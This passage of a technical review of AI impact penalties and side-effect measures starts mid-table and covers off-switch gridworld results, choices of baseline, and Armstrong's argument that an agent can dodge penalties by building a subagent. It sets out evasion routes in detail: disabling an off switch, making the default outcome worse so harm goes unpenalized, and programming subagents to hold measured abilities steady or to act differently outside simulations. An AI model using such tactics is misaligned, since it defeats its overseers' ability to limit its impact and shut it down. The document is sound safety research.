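| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Yes | Disabled |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | All | Yes | Left alone |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | All | Yes | Left alone |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | All | Yes | Disabled |
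| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | All | No | Disabled |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether gains count. When gains count, going from no abilities to full abilities is as large a deviation as the reverse, so disabling the switch brings a large penalty. Accepting shutdown brings no penalty, because the agent also goes off in the comparison world. The agent has no incentive to switch itself off early either, because if nobody was going to shut it down, the large loss of ability would bring a large penalty.

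Krakovna and colleagues ran the off-switch test separately in 2019, as reported in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, their agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when it counted all change. So the difference comes from whether the penalty counts gains, and attainable utility has no special advantage here. Turner likewise argues that relative reachability would pass all five of the original tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted all change.

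The two studies' results differed only for the starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues' result is easier to explain, because the agent is on in the starting state and staying on is hardly a change. The other result may depend on details such as whether the penalty still applies after shutdown.

### A penalty of 1 instead of 250

The last agent in the table counted all change and used a stepwise baseline, but it still disabled the switch. It learned by trial and error without a simulator, so it could compare its abilities only immediately after each action. Turner had seen the same problem in an early version of the test in 2018.

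Turner and colleagues explain the failure with a single auxiliary goal, staying on, which earns 1 point per step. At their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. If the agent does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, so they put the value at γ/(1 − γ) = 249. Disabling the switch at step 1 therefore incurs a penalty of 1, although comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. By their definition of the goal, the agent is on at step 1 whatever it does, so the penalty should arguably be 0, which makes the problem slightly worse.

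Attainable utility measures how well the agent *could* do from a given state, so it counts the option of disabling the switch one step later. If the agent waits until step 2, that option is gone. Doing nothing then leads straight to shutdown, and disabling the switch would incur a penalty of about 249. A one-step comparison therefore gives the agent a reason to disable the switch before shutdown is imminent. Inaction rollouts fix this because the simulated agent stays idle until it is shut down.

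The difference is large enough to change the agent's decision. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scaling term, which here is the 249 points available after doing nothing, and set β to 0.67. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent nets 1 − β = 0.33 points.

- With a one-step comparison, disabling the switch costs less than 0.003 points, so the agent disables it and comes out about 0.33 ahead.
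- With rollouts, disabling the switch costs about 0.67, so the whole plan comes to about −0.34 and the agent accepts shutdown.

These figures leave out the small penalties for ordinary movement, but they fit the results. The agent without rollouts left the switch alone only when β was above 1, and at those values the goal was no longer worth reaching.

### The cost of penalizing gains

Counting all change also discourages improvements. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* warns that counting all change can hinder desirable change more than counting only losses does. A robot that repairs a broken lift makes the upper floors reachable again, and its penalty can be as large as if it had broken a working lift. If the repair is the robot's task, the task reward can outweigh the penalty. But if the robot notices a loose wire while doing a different task, the penalty gives it a reason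 not to fix the wire.

A designer could give gains less weight than losses. With the figures above, the agent accepts shutdown only if gains count for at least half as much as losses. But if reaching the goal were worth 2 points instead of 1, gains would have to count for twice as much as losses. The right weight therefore depends on how much reward the agent would get by staying on, and a valuable task may require a weight so high that it discourages useful improvements.

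It isn't clear that an agent should always accept being switched off. It should if its supervisor has pressed the off button, but if a cleaner is about to trip over the power cable, the owner would probably want the agent to move the cable. Staying on preserves the same abilities in both cases, so the penalty is the same. The gridworld doesn't include this distinction, and an agent would need information about who wants it off and why to handle both cases.

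### The chemical plant

Counting gains and losses correctly still doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It can make the same product through various reactions that produce different waste, and its reward is proportional to the production rate. The penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant. Some of the possible waste, such as oxygen, is harmless, and some is toxic.

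Here are some invented figures for one day:

| Choice | Task reward | Waste | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction | 10 | 2 tonnes, toxic | 10 − 2β |
| Second reaction | 10 | 6 tonnes, oxygen | 10 − 6β |
| Leave the plant idle | 0 | None | 0 |

The first reaction is best for any β between 0 and 5, and above 5 the plant stays idle, so no positive β leads the system to choose the oxygen.

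The penalty can even cause the harm. Suppose the second reaction is a little more productive and earns 11. Without a penalty, the system picks it and releases only oxygen. With any β between 0.25 and 5, it switches to the toxic reaction. A designer who saw the toxic waste and raised β would change nothing until β was high enough to shut down the plant.

The same measure discourages good side effects. Lindner and colleagues add that if the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, people would want it to do so, but an impact penalty would encourage it not to. They accept that such very good surprises may be unlikely.

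Measures of ability do somewhat better than tonnes, because a poisoned river hinders any goal that needs clean water. But they still miss harms that leave the agent's abilities intact. Krakovna acknowledged in 2018 that people may care about some effects that don't reduce future options. A plant that keeps the neighbours awake, for example, may not make any state harder for the agent to reach. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that, under reachability measures, a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step carries a large negative reward. If the plant could clean the river tomorrow at ruinous cost, the river would count as only slightly damaged.

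Weather raises the same difficulty, because an agent's ordinary movements can change it harmlessly or cause a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues argue that if the measure can't distinguish these outcomes, a high β will stop the agent from moving and a low one may allow real damage. A coarser description of the world hides some irrelevant differences, but small disturbances can grow until they show up in it too. A more capable system may also need a more detailed description to predict the effects of its actions.

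The obvious remedy is to make the measure reflect which changes matter. A designer can give more weight to some states, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, or choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as clean water. This would be fairly easy for the chemical plant, since chemists know which waste is toxic. In general, Lindner and colleagues consider the choice of values an open problem, because a designer can get them wrong over the full range of situations as easily as a reward function. The plant example suggests that a designer who uses an impact penalty can list fewer harms, but still has to list some.

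### Ranking shutdown above low impact

In the off-switch test, one penalty has to both limit damage and keep the agent willing to accept shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses separate parts of the reward for these two purposes. Its basic model is a one-round game in which an assistant can act immediately, which disables its off switch; propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or turn the assistant off; or switch itself off. The assistant's reward is a weighted sum of five terms, and the weights enforce a ranking among them.

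The weights below are an invented example that satisfies Nayebi's conditions. The example assumes that the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact the measure can register is 0.1.

| Term | Possible values | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference: waiting for the person's answer | −1 or 1 | 34 |
| Switch access: keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| Truthfulness: sending no false messages | −1 or 1 | 22 |
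| Low impact: preserving attainable utility | −1 to 0 | 21 |
| Task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Waiting gains the assistant 68 points on the first term compared with acting immediately or switching itself off. It could lose at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 points on truthfulness, impact and the task together, and waiting doesn't affect the switch. The assistant therefore always waits, however valuable the task is within its limits.

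Acceptance of shutdown therefore no longer depends on how the impact measure treats gains. Nayebi's impact term still counts all change, averaged over the assistant's beliefs about the state of the world. But a designer using the same ranking could count only losses in that term, which would leave the assistant free to make improvements. The assistant could then also gain money or access without a penalty, as long as the off switch kept working and the assistant waited for approval.

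The ranking effectively bans any measurable impact. In the example, the smallest measurable impact carries a penalty of 0.1 · 21 = 2.1 points, while the best and worst task outcomes differ by only 2. An assistant asked for an omelette would therefore never choose to break an egg if losing the egg measurably affected any auxiliary goal.

The ranking also doesn't identify which changes are harmful. An impact term that counted tonnes of waste would still favour the toxic reaction over the oxygen, but a person would now have to approve the choice. Nayebi proves that this isn't enough by itself, because an assistant can defer perfectly and still do harm if the person approves everything. The guarantee that people benefit assumes an overseer who always shuts the assistant down when letting it continue has a worse expected result, so at the chemical plant the overseer would have to recognize the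 toxic reaction.

The paper offers proofs but no experiments. Its extension to many rounds holds only if the immediate loss from breaking a safety rule outweighs anything the assistant might gain later by breaking it. Nayebi notes that raising the weight on deference can achieve this for the first term only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2. Otherwise the designer has to limit later rewards, for example by clipping them.

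The stated condition is even stricter for the impact term. The margin that protects this term is smaller than the fourth weight, while the proof's allowance for later rewards is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which means a reward two steps away counts for less than 1.3% of its value. Turner and colleagues' off-switch agents used a discount factor of 0.996.

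## When doing nothing is a bad standard of comparison

Even a good deviation measure gives the wrong result if the comparison world is a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues end their 2018 paper with the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any moment, the car leaves the road and crashes. A stepwise inaction baseline compares an agent that spills coffee in the car with one that has just crashed it, so the spill isn't penalized.

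### The coffee and the crash

Suppose there are three goals, each worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it: clean seats, an unhurt passenger and a working car. One step without steering ruins all three. These are the deviations, averaged over the goals:

| Action | Parked, either measure | On a bend, losses only | On a bend, all change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup upright | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spill the coffee | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
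| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the measure counts only losses, the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee on a bend, because doing nothing there would have wrecked the car. If it counts all change, the agent is penalized for every bend it gets round safely, and spilling the coffee reduces the penalty because it makes the outcome a little more like the wreck. The agent would then minimize its penalty by letting go of the wheel.

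Inaction rollouts don't help, because in the future that starts from the agent's actual state, the simulated agent stops steering one step later. The car crashes in both futures, so the penalty is close to zero whatever happens to the coffee.

More generally, let g be how much worse a goal fares under the default than if the agent acts carefully, and let L be how much worse it fares if the agent acts carelessly. A measure that counts only losses gives the careless action a penalty of max(L − g, 0), so the first g of the loss goes unpenalized. A measure that counts all change gives |L − g| for the careless action and g for the careful one, so it penalizes carelessness more only if L is greater than 2g. Under either measure, the worse the default, the more harm an agent can do without an added penalty.

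Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm. The inaction baseline usually avoids the problem, because the car never sets off in its comparison world. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over a moving car from a person. The car in the comparison world then crashes at the start, so the agent isn't penalized for causing similar harms during the rest of the drive.

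Definitions of harm can have the same weakness. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of a decision by how much better things would have gone under a default decision, with a minimum of zero. If the default decision leads to a crash, spilling the coffee doesn't count as harm.

### Making the default worse

If a bad default hides harm, an agent may gain by creating such a default. Suppose an agent runs the pumps in a large building. Each day it can take a shortcut that floods a laboratory, and the cleaners repair the damage overnight. The shortcut earns 2 extra points but adds 3 to the penalty, so the agent avoids it.

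Now suppose the agent rewires the pumps so that the whole building floods on any step when it does nothing. With a stepwise baseline and a measure that counts only losses, the shortcut becomes free, because doing nothing would flood the laboratory too. The agent can then earn 2 extra points every day. What it pays for the rewiring depends on whether the penalty looks ahead:

- Without rollouts, the rewiring costs nothing, since the building is still dry and the agent is able to keep it dry.
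- With rollouts, the agent pays once for the predicted flood. If that costs 40 points, the shortcut has repaid it after 20 days, ignoring discounting, and every later day is profit.

In the second case, the agent gains because people keep repairing the damage, which lets it cause the damage again. If the damage is permanent, the agent has in effect taken the full penalty in advance. This doesn't reduce its total penalty, but it leaves the agent with no further reason to protect anything the flood would have ruined.

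Counting all change doesn't solve this. Without rollouts, the agent would receive a penalty at every step for keeping the building dry, and it could stop the penalties by letting the building flood.

All of this is deduced from the formula rather than shown by experiment. The closest published case is in Arbital, where an agent builds a backup that would do its job if the agent stopped, so that doing nothing leads to much the same world as acting. The inaction baseline is safer here because its comparison world branches off before the agent can touch the pumps, though it also gives the agent an incentive to offset.

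### When every action changes the weather

The opposite failure occurs when doing nothing is harmless but doing anything changes almost everything. A robot that crosses a yard can change the weather months later, so if the penalty compares one actual history with one do-nothing history, every useful action appears to have an enormous impact.

Suppose careful work earns 10 points and careless work earns 12. Carelessness adds 5 to the deviation, and any action adds 100 by changing the weather.

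- Careful work nets 10 − 100β.
- Careless work nets 12 − 105β.
- Doing nothing nets 0.

The agent works carelessly for any penalty weight β up to about 0.11 and stays idle above that. It prefers careful work to careless work only if β is above 0.4, but at those weights it prefers staying idle to either. No value of β makes the agent work carefully unless the weather adds less than 25.

Lindner and colleagues point out that this matters mainly for actions an agent needs in many tasks, such as moving. The agent could easily do without firing an onboard weapon if that were the only action with such large effects.

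A designer might start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might stay idle through a million reductions and then behave dangerously after the next one. In the example above, no setting is safe. Naiff and Goel add that designers may misjudge which settings are safe, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

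If the deviation measure has an upper limit, every action may reach it, and the penalty then no longer affects which action the agent chooses. Arbital gives the example of an AI that causes a hurricane on purpose, since all the air molecules were going to end up somewhere else anyway. Alternatively, the AI might build a weather-control system so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

### Why better prediction makes this worse

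An agent with a crude model of the world predicts that most things will stay the same when it moves, so its penalties are small and it may do well in tests. With a powerful physics engine, the same agent would foresee far more consequences of each movement and be penalized for all of them. Arbital warns that an AI could therefore be safe in training and unsafe later, possibly after it has become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

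Limiting the agent's foresight would be a poor solution because, as Lindner and colleagues argue, an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects. The penalty therefore has to improve as the agent gets better at prediction.

### Coarser descriptions

Armstrong and Levinstein's first remedy is to compare worlds only on a long list of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, so that the position of an atom makes no difference. The list has to leave out direct signs that the AI is running, such as its own electricity consumption, but it might include the electricity consumption of the whole county.

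Small disturbances can still grow large enough to show up in such quantities, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be a far smaller change, measured by the mass displaced.

Someone therefore has to choose quantities that people care about. In her 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if it is ordinary water, but the robot needs to know something about their preferences to tell whether they would. She doubted that an impact measure could be both useful and value-neutral.

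### Comparing probabilities

The second remedy is to compare how likely different futures are, instead of comparing two particular histories. Lindner and colleagues write p(s | A) for the probability of state s given the agent's actions A, and p(s | B) for its probability given the baseline's actions B. The penalty would measure the difference between these two probabilities, each averaged over every outside disturbance.

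Suppose each of 1,000 towns has an independent 5% chance of being hit by a storm this month. A robot's slightest movement changes which towns the storms reach, but not each town's chance of being hit. The robot could also deliberately steer a storm to one town.

| What the penalty compares | Ordinary work | Ordinary work plus one steered storm |
|---|---|---|
| Two histories: average number of towns that differ | 95 | 96 |
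| Probabilities: total change over all towns | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the number of differing towns varies by about 9 between comparisons, so the effect of the steered storm can't be distinguished from that variation. In the second row, only the steered storm contributes to the number.

The result depends heavily on how the designer measures the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein rule out the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it becomes infinite when something is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other, as is the case here with the AI being switched on. One alternative they suggest is the largest change in the probability of any single combination of the chosen quantities. But 1,000 towns give 2^1000 combinations of storms and calm, each extremely unlikely. An AI that doubled the chance of a storm in every town would barely change this measure,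 although it would cause 50 extra storms on average. Adding up the changes in each town's chance of a storm would detect the increase.

Arbital objects that counting only foreseeable effects might permit an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. That depends on whether the penalty counts the largest change in any one person's risk or the sum of everyone's changes. If the poison will kill one unknown person out of a million, the largest change is one in a million, but the changes add up to one death.

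If the AI could forecast the weather exactly, with and without its own movements, every probability would be 0 or 1 and the total change would return to about 95. Armstrong and Levinstein note that their approach is easier if the AI has difficulty predicting chaotic events. The approach is therefore likely to work less well as the AI gets better at prediction.

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that compared probabilities in this way. SafeLife's side-effect score comes close because it compares long-run averages, but it is meant for testing agents, not training them.

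In *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, Chen, Wang and Li (2026) built a model that learns which future events an action makes more or less likely, compared with the average of the available actions. They copied a simulated physical system once for each action and gave every copy the same random disturbances over 12 steps, so anything unrelated to the first action cancelled out. In four simulated environments with 64 irrelevant variables mixed into the observations, the model ranked actions better than models that predict whole futures. The model isn't an impact penalty, and the irrelevant variables changed in the same way whatever the agent did. In a chaotic world, the agent's own movement sets off the irrelevant changes, so giving each copy the same disturbances wouldn't remove them.

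### People don't leave an idle machine alone

Designers who use an inaction baseline usually imagine that the AI does nothing and everyone carries on as before. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if their start signal failed to arrive, people would probably try to turn the AI on again.

Suppose a warehouse robot takes a shortcut and breaks a crate. In the comparison world it stands still, so the owner soon replaces it with another robot of the same model, which takes the same shortcut and breaks the same crate. From then on the crate is broken in both worlds, so the penalty doesn't count it against the first robot. If the replacement were more destructive, even more of the first robot's damage would go unpenalized.

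Turner raised a further difficulty in 2018. A sufficiently similar replacement would also work out what would happen if it did nothing and people adjusted and restarted it, as would the next replacement, and it isn't clear where this would end. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the AI to ignore future attempts to turn it on. That makes the comparison world definite but unrealistic, since it assumes people would lose interest in the machine.

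The stepwise baseline mostly avoids this problem. An owner wouldn't replace a robot because it paused for one step. With inaction rollouts, the robot goes idle in both simulated futures, so the owner's response largely cancels out.

### Choosing another default

The main alternatives treat the car as follows:

| Default | Ordinary driving | Spilled coffee | Can the agent worsen the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
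| Do nothing at this step | Differs greatly from a crash | Hidden by the crash | Yes |
| Never deployed | Differs from an empty road | Counts | No |
| Expert policy, such as following the road | Almost no difference | Counts | Sometimes |
| What people expected | Almost no difference | Counts if unexpected | Yes, by lowering expectations |

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default for the car, but find it hard to define such a policy independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues say that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge can take a long time and isn't always possible. In 2021 they considered this an open problem that had to be solved before anyone could use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

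Choosing a standard of comparison is easier for office software, where many risky actions have an obvious cautious version. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the extra risk of each action compared with a safe default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed change. A contract fixes each action's default in advance, so the operator can't pick a more convenient one after seeing the charge. The agent gets no credit for an action that is safer than its default.

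Even when the default action is fixed, an agent can change its consequences. If an agent arranges for a customer's account to close unless an email goes out, the default of saving a draft becomes harmful. The contract would need to cover such arrangements too. The paper contains proofs and leaves the experiments to companion work.

Comparing the agent with a world in which nobody deployed it avoids both the crash and the incentive to worsen the default. Krakovna has defended this choice for driving, where the comparison is with never leaving the garage. One objection is that if this standard applies to all drivers, the comparison is with permanently empty roads. Everyone else on the road then counts as having an impact on you all the time, because they keep you from driving at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when the comparison should begin for an agent that runs for years without distinct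 episodes.

The last alternative is to compare what the agent does with what the people concerned expected it to do. This matches how people talk about impact. Under the stepwise baseline, other drivers constantly affect you by staying conscious at the wheel. Compared with what you expect, their normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls unconscious and causes an accident has a large one.

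Krakovna replied that this is also a counterfactual, because someone has to model how the world would have unfolded as expected. She said it requires a lot of subjective information from people, which may be hard to get, and that people may not have one definite expectation. She gave the example of being surprised by someone's behaviour while part of her thought it was predictable from what they had done before. She still thought the idea was a good source of intuition about what feels impactful to people, which was all its proponent had claimed.

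It would have another weakness as a penalty. If a car spills coffee every morning, its passengers will soon expect it to, and the car will no longer be penalized for the spills.

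## Acting through a second agent

An agent that can build machines or write programs can also build another agent to do its work. Many impact penalties depend only on what the penalized agent does or could do, so they can miss the work of a subagent. Stuart Armstrong described this problem in a series of posts in early 2020, using toy worlds and short proofs.

### A robot that must not learn to teleport

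In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot starts at one end of a long corridor and earns its task reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the other end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. This represents becoming very powerful, which the designer wants to prevent.

The penalty is attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that nobody can reach on foot. The robot's quickest way there is to walk to the nearest glowing square and teleport. With a discount factor of 0.9, its ability at this goal is 0.9³ = 0.73 when it is two moves from a glowing square and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is one move away. Stepping closer or further away therefore incurs a penalty. If the penalty weight β is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest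 glowing square, and reaches the blue button without ever gaining the power to teleport.

Suppose the robot can reach parts for a subagent and assemble it while staying two moves from a glowing square. The robot's own best route to the red button doesn't change, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. The robot then stands still permanently, while the subagent walks to the glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The robot does better this way if walking down the corridor would take over three turns longer than building the subagent. If the task reward requires the robot itself to be on the button, the subagent can disable the robot and carry it there.

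### Why standing still is free

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a no-op never incurs a penalty because the actual and comparison worlds are then the same, including whatever a subagent does at that step. Once the subagent is running, the agent can avoid a penalty by doing nothing, so the penalty covers only the steps that lead up to the subagent's creation.

Those steps can also go unpenalized, as Armstrong argues in *In theory: does building the subagent have an "impact"?*. Suppose the agent can build a subagent in a single action, and the subagent can see what policy the agent is following. The agent programs the subagent to take itself apart if the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, and otherwise to get on with the task. Attainable utility measures how well the agent would do if it switched to an auxiliary goal. In that case the subagent would disappear, and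 the agent would do only as well as if it had spent the turn doing nothing, so the penalty is zero. Because the agent never switches, the subagent never takes itself apart.

The subagent can get the same result by helping or hindering the agent at random. Suppose the agent's ability at some goal would be 0.6 without a subagent, 0.9 with its full help and 0.3 with its full opposition. If the subagent is equally likely to help or oppose fully, the agent's expected ability stays at 0.6.

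The agent has to choose this rule before it assembles the subagent, because a half-built subagent that it could still program for any purpose would increase its abilities. Armstrong considers the building stage the part of his argument most open to criticism. He shows that the agent can build the subagent without a penalty in some layouts, and reasons that a superintelligent agent could probably do the same in most others because nobody has proved that it can't, which is weak support. However, building the subagent only has to incur a smaller penalty than doing the job itself.

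### Measures of an agent and measures of the world

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what one particular agent could do from its present state. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, since their value depends on which agent the designer has in mind. Other measures refer only to the world. The main example is Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, which they call "twenty billion questions". Naiff and Goel give a simple version. If φᵢ(s) is the value of fact i in state s, then

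d(s, b) = E[ maxᵢ | φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b) | ]

where E is the expected value and the maximum picks out the fact that has changed most. Nobody's abilities appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether the agent or its subagent changed the air pressure.

This isn't enough to save the stepwise baseline, because the facts are the same in both worlds whenever the agent does nothing. With the inaction baseline, the comparison world never contains a subagent, so every fact that the subagent changes counts. Armstrong's results, which he collects in *Subagents and impact measures*, are as follows:

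| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in listed facts (twenty billion questions) | Fails | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's abilities (relative reachability) | Fails | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Fails | Mostly fails |
| All change in the agent's abilities (attainable utility) | Fails | Holds for losses, mostly fails for gains |

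Gains and losses differ because two agents working together can do at least as much as one. Let V be how well the agent could do at some goal, given how it has programmed the subagent to respond. Let V₂ be how well the two could do if both pursued that goal. V₂ can't be less than V. For example, V and the baseline ability could both be 0.5 while V₂ is 1.

- A penalty on losses gives max(0.5 − 0.5, 0) = 0. The pair hasn't lost any ability either, so the measure is right.
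- A penalty on gains also gives max(0.5 − 0.5, 0) = 0, but the pair has gained 0.5.

To hide a gain, the agent has to give up some control over the subagent. If the subagent would obey an order to go to the red button, the agent's measured ability would include getting the button pressed that way. But if the agent gives the subagent its only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the button itself, and it needs a subagent that would obey to hide the loss. Under a penalty on all change, the best subagent would obey just enough to keep every ability at its baseline value.

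A penalty on gains still has some effect. If the subagent were going to press the red button, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so its measured ability would rise. The rule "don't become able to press the red button" therefore becomes "don't press it", which is much weaker. The designer chose the red button as a sign of the power to teleport, but a subagent can teleport repeatedly without pressing it.

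Armstrong thought this undermined attainable utility, which is meant to limit an agent's power, more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep options open. But the entries marked "holds" mean only that a subagent offers no direct way around the penalty. Naiff and Goel point out that a subagent can still bring more power, and a sufficiently powerful agent could do a lot of damage while keeping all its old options. A list of facts has a similar limit. According to Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI that controlled the world could set every listed fact to any value, so the list has to detect the AI before it gains that control. They also warn that several AIs might together have a large impact even if each has a low impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but describe this as a patch.

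### Charging for the creation

Krakovna objected that Armstrong was testing the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts. In that form it misses all delayed effects, including those of a subagent. With rollouts, the subagent keeps working in the simulated future, so the agent is penalized for all of the subagent's predicted effects when it creates the subagent.

In an invented example, the penalty counts changed facts and β is 1. A robot can do a job itself, which earns 10 points and changes 6 facts, or build a subagent to do it. Building the subagent changes 1 fact. The subagent finishes sooner, so the robot earns 12 points, but the subagent changes 40 more facts.

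| Plan | Stepwise, no rollouts | Stepwise, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job itself | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Build the subagent | 12 − 1 = 11 | 12 − 41 = −29 |

The penalty in Armstrong's corridor measures the robot's abilities instead, and there the robot can create the subagent without penalty even with rollouts. Krakovna explained that this happens because the auxiliary goal counts only the robot itself pressing the red button, and because the subagent never goes to that button. If the goal counted anyone pressing it and the subagent did press it, the rollout would include this and the robot would be penalized. She concluded that an agent can avoid the penalty only with subagents that don't achieve any auxiliary goal, which she thought limited the problem. A designer could also add a goal that almost any subagent would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one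 before the subagent's creation.

Armstrong replied that this requires a definition of a subagent, which he suspected nobody could give. A subagent needn't have anything like a mind. In one of his examples it is a boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button, and there is no sensible way to say what the boulder could have done instead. This is a serious problem for adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but Krakovna's proposal doesn't need those abilities. She answered that the designer only has to recognize the starting state, and a simulation can follow a rolling boulder as easily as a robot.

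Armstrong's other objection, made in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, is harder to answer. He pointed out that the penalty for creating a subagent has to be larger than the penalty the agent would incur without one. Almost any useful action shifts some of the agent's abilities a little, while an intelligent subagent can adjust them precisely enough to cancel the shifts. Creating a subagent may therefore incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job. Doing nothing forever would incur an even smaller one, but designers want the agent to do something, so they set β low enough to make some useful plan worthwhile. Of the useful plans, creating a subagent may have the smallest penalty. Krakovna's extra goal doesn't prevent this, because moving a chair also takes the world out of its starting state.

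Krakovna agreed that the comparison with other plans matters, but maintained that the penalty would reflect any impact the subagent had in the rollouts. This seems right when the penalty measures a list of facts. When it measures abilities, the answer depends on whether a subagent can do something drastic while holding every measured ability steady, which should get harder as the designer adds goals. In the comments on *(In)action rollouts*, one reader doubted that a subagent could do this for every goal and every future time step unless it did nothing. Armstrong answered that it depends on how soon the subagent can tell which goal the agent is pursuing. If it can tell at once, it has to deal with only one goal at a time; otherwise it has to stay ready for many.

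### An inaction baseline from the moment of creation

Krakovna and Armstrong did agree that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent. The agent does nothing after that, so the only comparison that matters is the one made at the moment of creation, between two futures in which the agent is inactive, one with the subagent and one without it.

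This moves the penalty from the middle column of Armstrong's table to the right-hand one. A penalty based on a list of facts now covers what the subagent does, as does a penalty on losses of ability, but gains in ability still mostly go unpenalized.

The change also reintroduces offsetting. The agent now receives the smallest penalty when its subagent finishes the job and then reverses it, as in Turner's example of a machine that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back.

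Krakovna noticed another reason for an agent to delegate. An agent that drives a car can incur a penalty for every bend it rounds safely. If it builds an autopilot before it sets off, it incurs only one penalty for the whole drive. She considered this a general fault of rollouts that researchers needed to fix.

Delay is a bigger problem with subagents than with vases. A vase on a belt breaks when it reaches the end, but an agent can program a subagent to wait until the rollout is over, or until discounting has reduced the penalty for its effects to almost nothing.

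Armstrong also looked for a way around the new baseline. In the simulated futures, the agent does nothing. The real agent could instead make a tiny gesture, at almost no loss to itself, which the subagent could treat as a sign that it isn't in a simulation. The subagent would then hold the agent's abilities steady only in the futures that the penalty measures. But a rollout that starts just after the gesture would include a subagent that has just stopped holding them steady. The trick therefore seems to need a fresh gesture at every step and a subagent that resumes holding the abilities steady as soon as the gestures stop. Even then, it wouldn't hide changes to a list of facts.

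### Not yet tested in trained agents

Nobody appears to have tested Armstrong's argument in trained agents. He worked out his examples by hand, and Naiff and Goel's 2023 review repeats the argument without citing an experiment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested the attainable utility penalty in worlds much larger than the original gridworlds, but it measured damage to patterns of cells, not delegation. The argument is good evidence about what some penalties reward, but it doesn't show how often a trained agent would find the loophole.

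The nearest formal work, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), concerns a stop button. It models an agent in a car factory that can build a second assembly line run by a subagent. One kind of subagent stops when the agent signals it to, and the other keeps making petrol cars whatever happens. Both cost the same to build. An agent with no special provision for the stop button takes account of what happens after someone presses it, so it has a reason to avoid the line that can't be stopped. The model treats subagents as new physical processes that the agent can start, which avoids having to define an agent. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes defining and proving safety properties for the creation and control of subagents as a still largely open problem.

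Some experiments with several language-model agents are related to this problem but don't test it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, where agents do one another favours, automatic reports that traced broken tests to the exact code responsible reduced harm to 20.7% of risky favours, slightly lower than the penalty did. With those reports, the agents also granted more favours, 87% of those requested. This suggests that tracing damage to its source can work at least as well as a penalty, but these agents hadn't created one another and had no reason to hide what they delegated.

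The argument is also relevant to recent penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lets a designer score facts about the world instead of the agent's abilities. But if its baseline action is to do nothing, an agent gets the same score as the baseline once it has delegated its work. Nayebi's ranking puts low impact above the task, so a subagent that kept every measured ability steady could be the only way to do some jobs without losing points on impact, though a person would still have to approve its creation.

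## Lowering the measured penalty without lowering the impact

An agent may be able to reduce the penalty a program computes while changing the world as much as before. For example, it can hand the work to a subagent, change the unit of measurement, or give up abilities it never meant to use.

### Why the penalty needs a unit

The scale of attainable utility is arbitrary. If a designer multiplies every reward for an auxiliary goal by 1,000, the best way to pursue that goal stays the same, but its contribution to the raw penalty grows 1,000-fold. A higher discount factor also makes long-lasting goals count for more. Without a correction, a value of β that is strict in one environment could have no meaningful effect in another.

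Turner's solution is to divide the raw penalty by a scaling term:

penalized reward = r − β · (raw penalty) / (scale)

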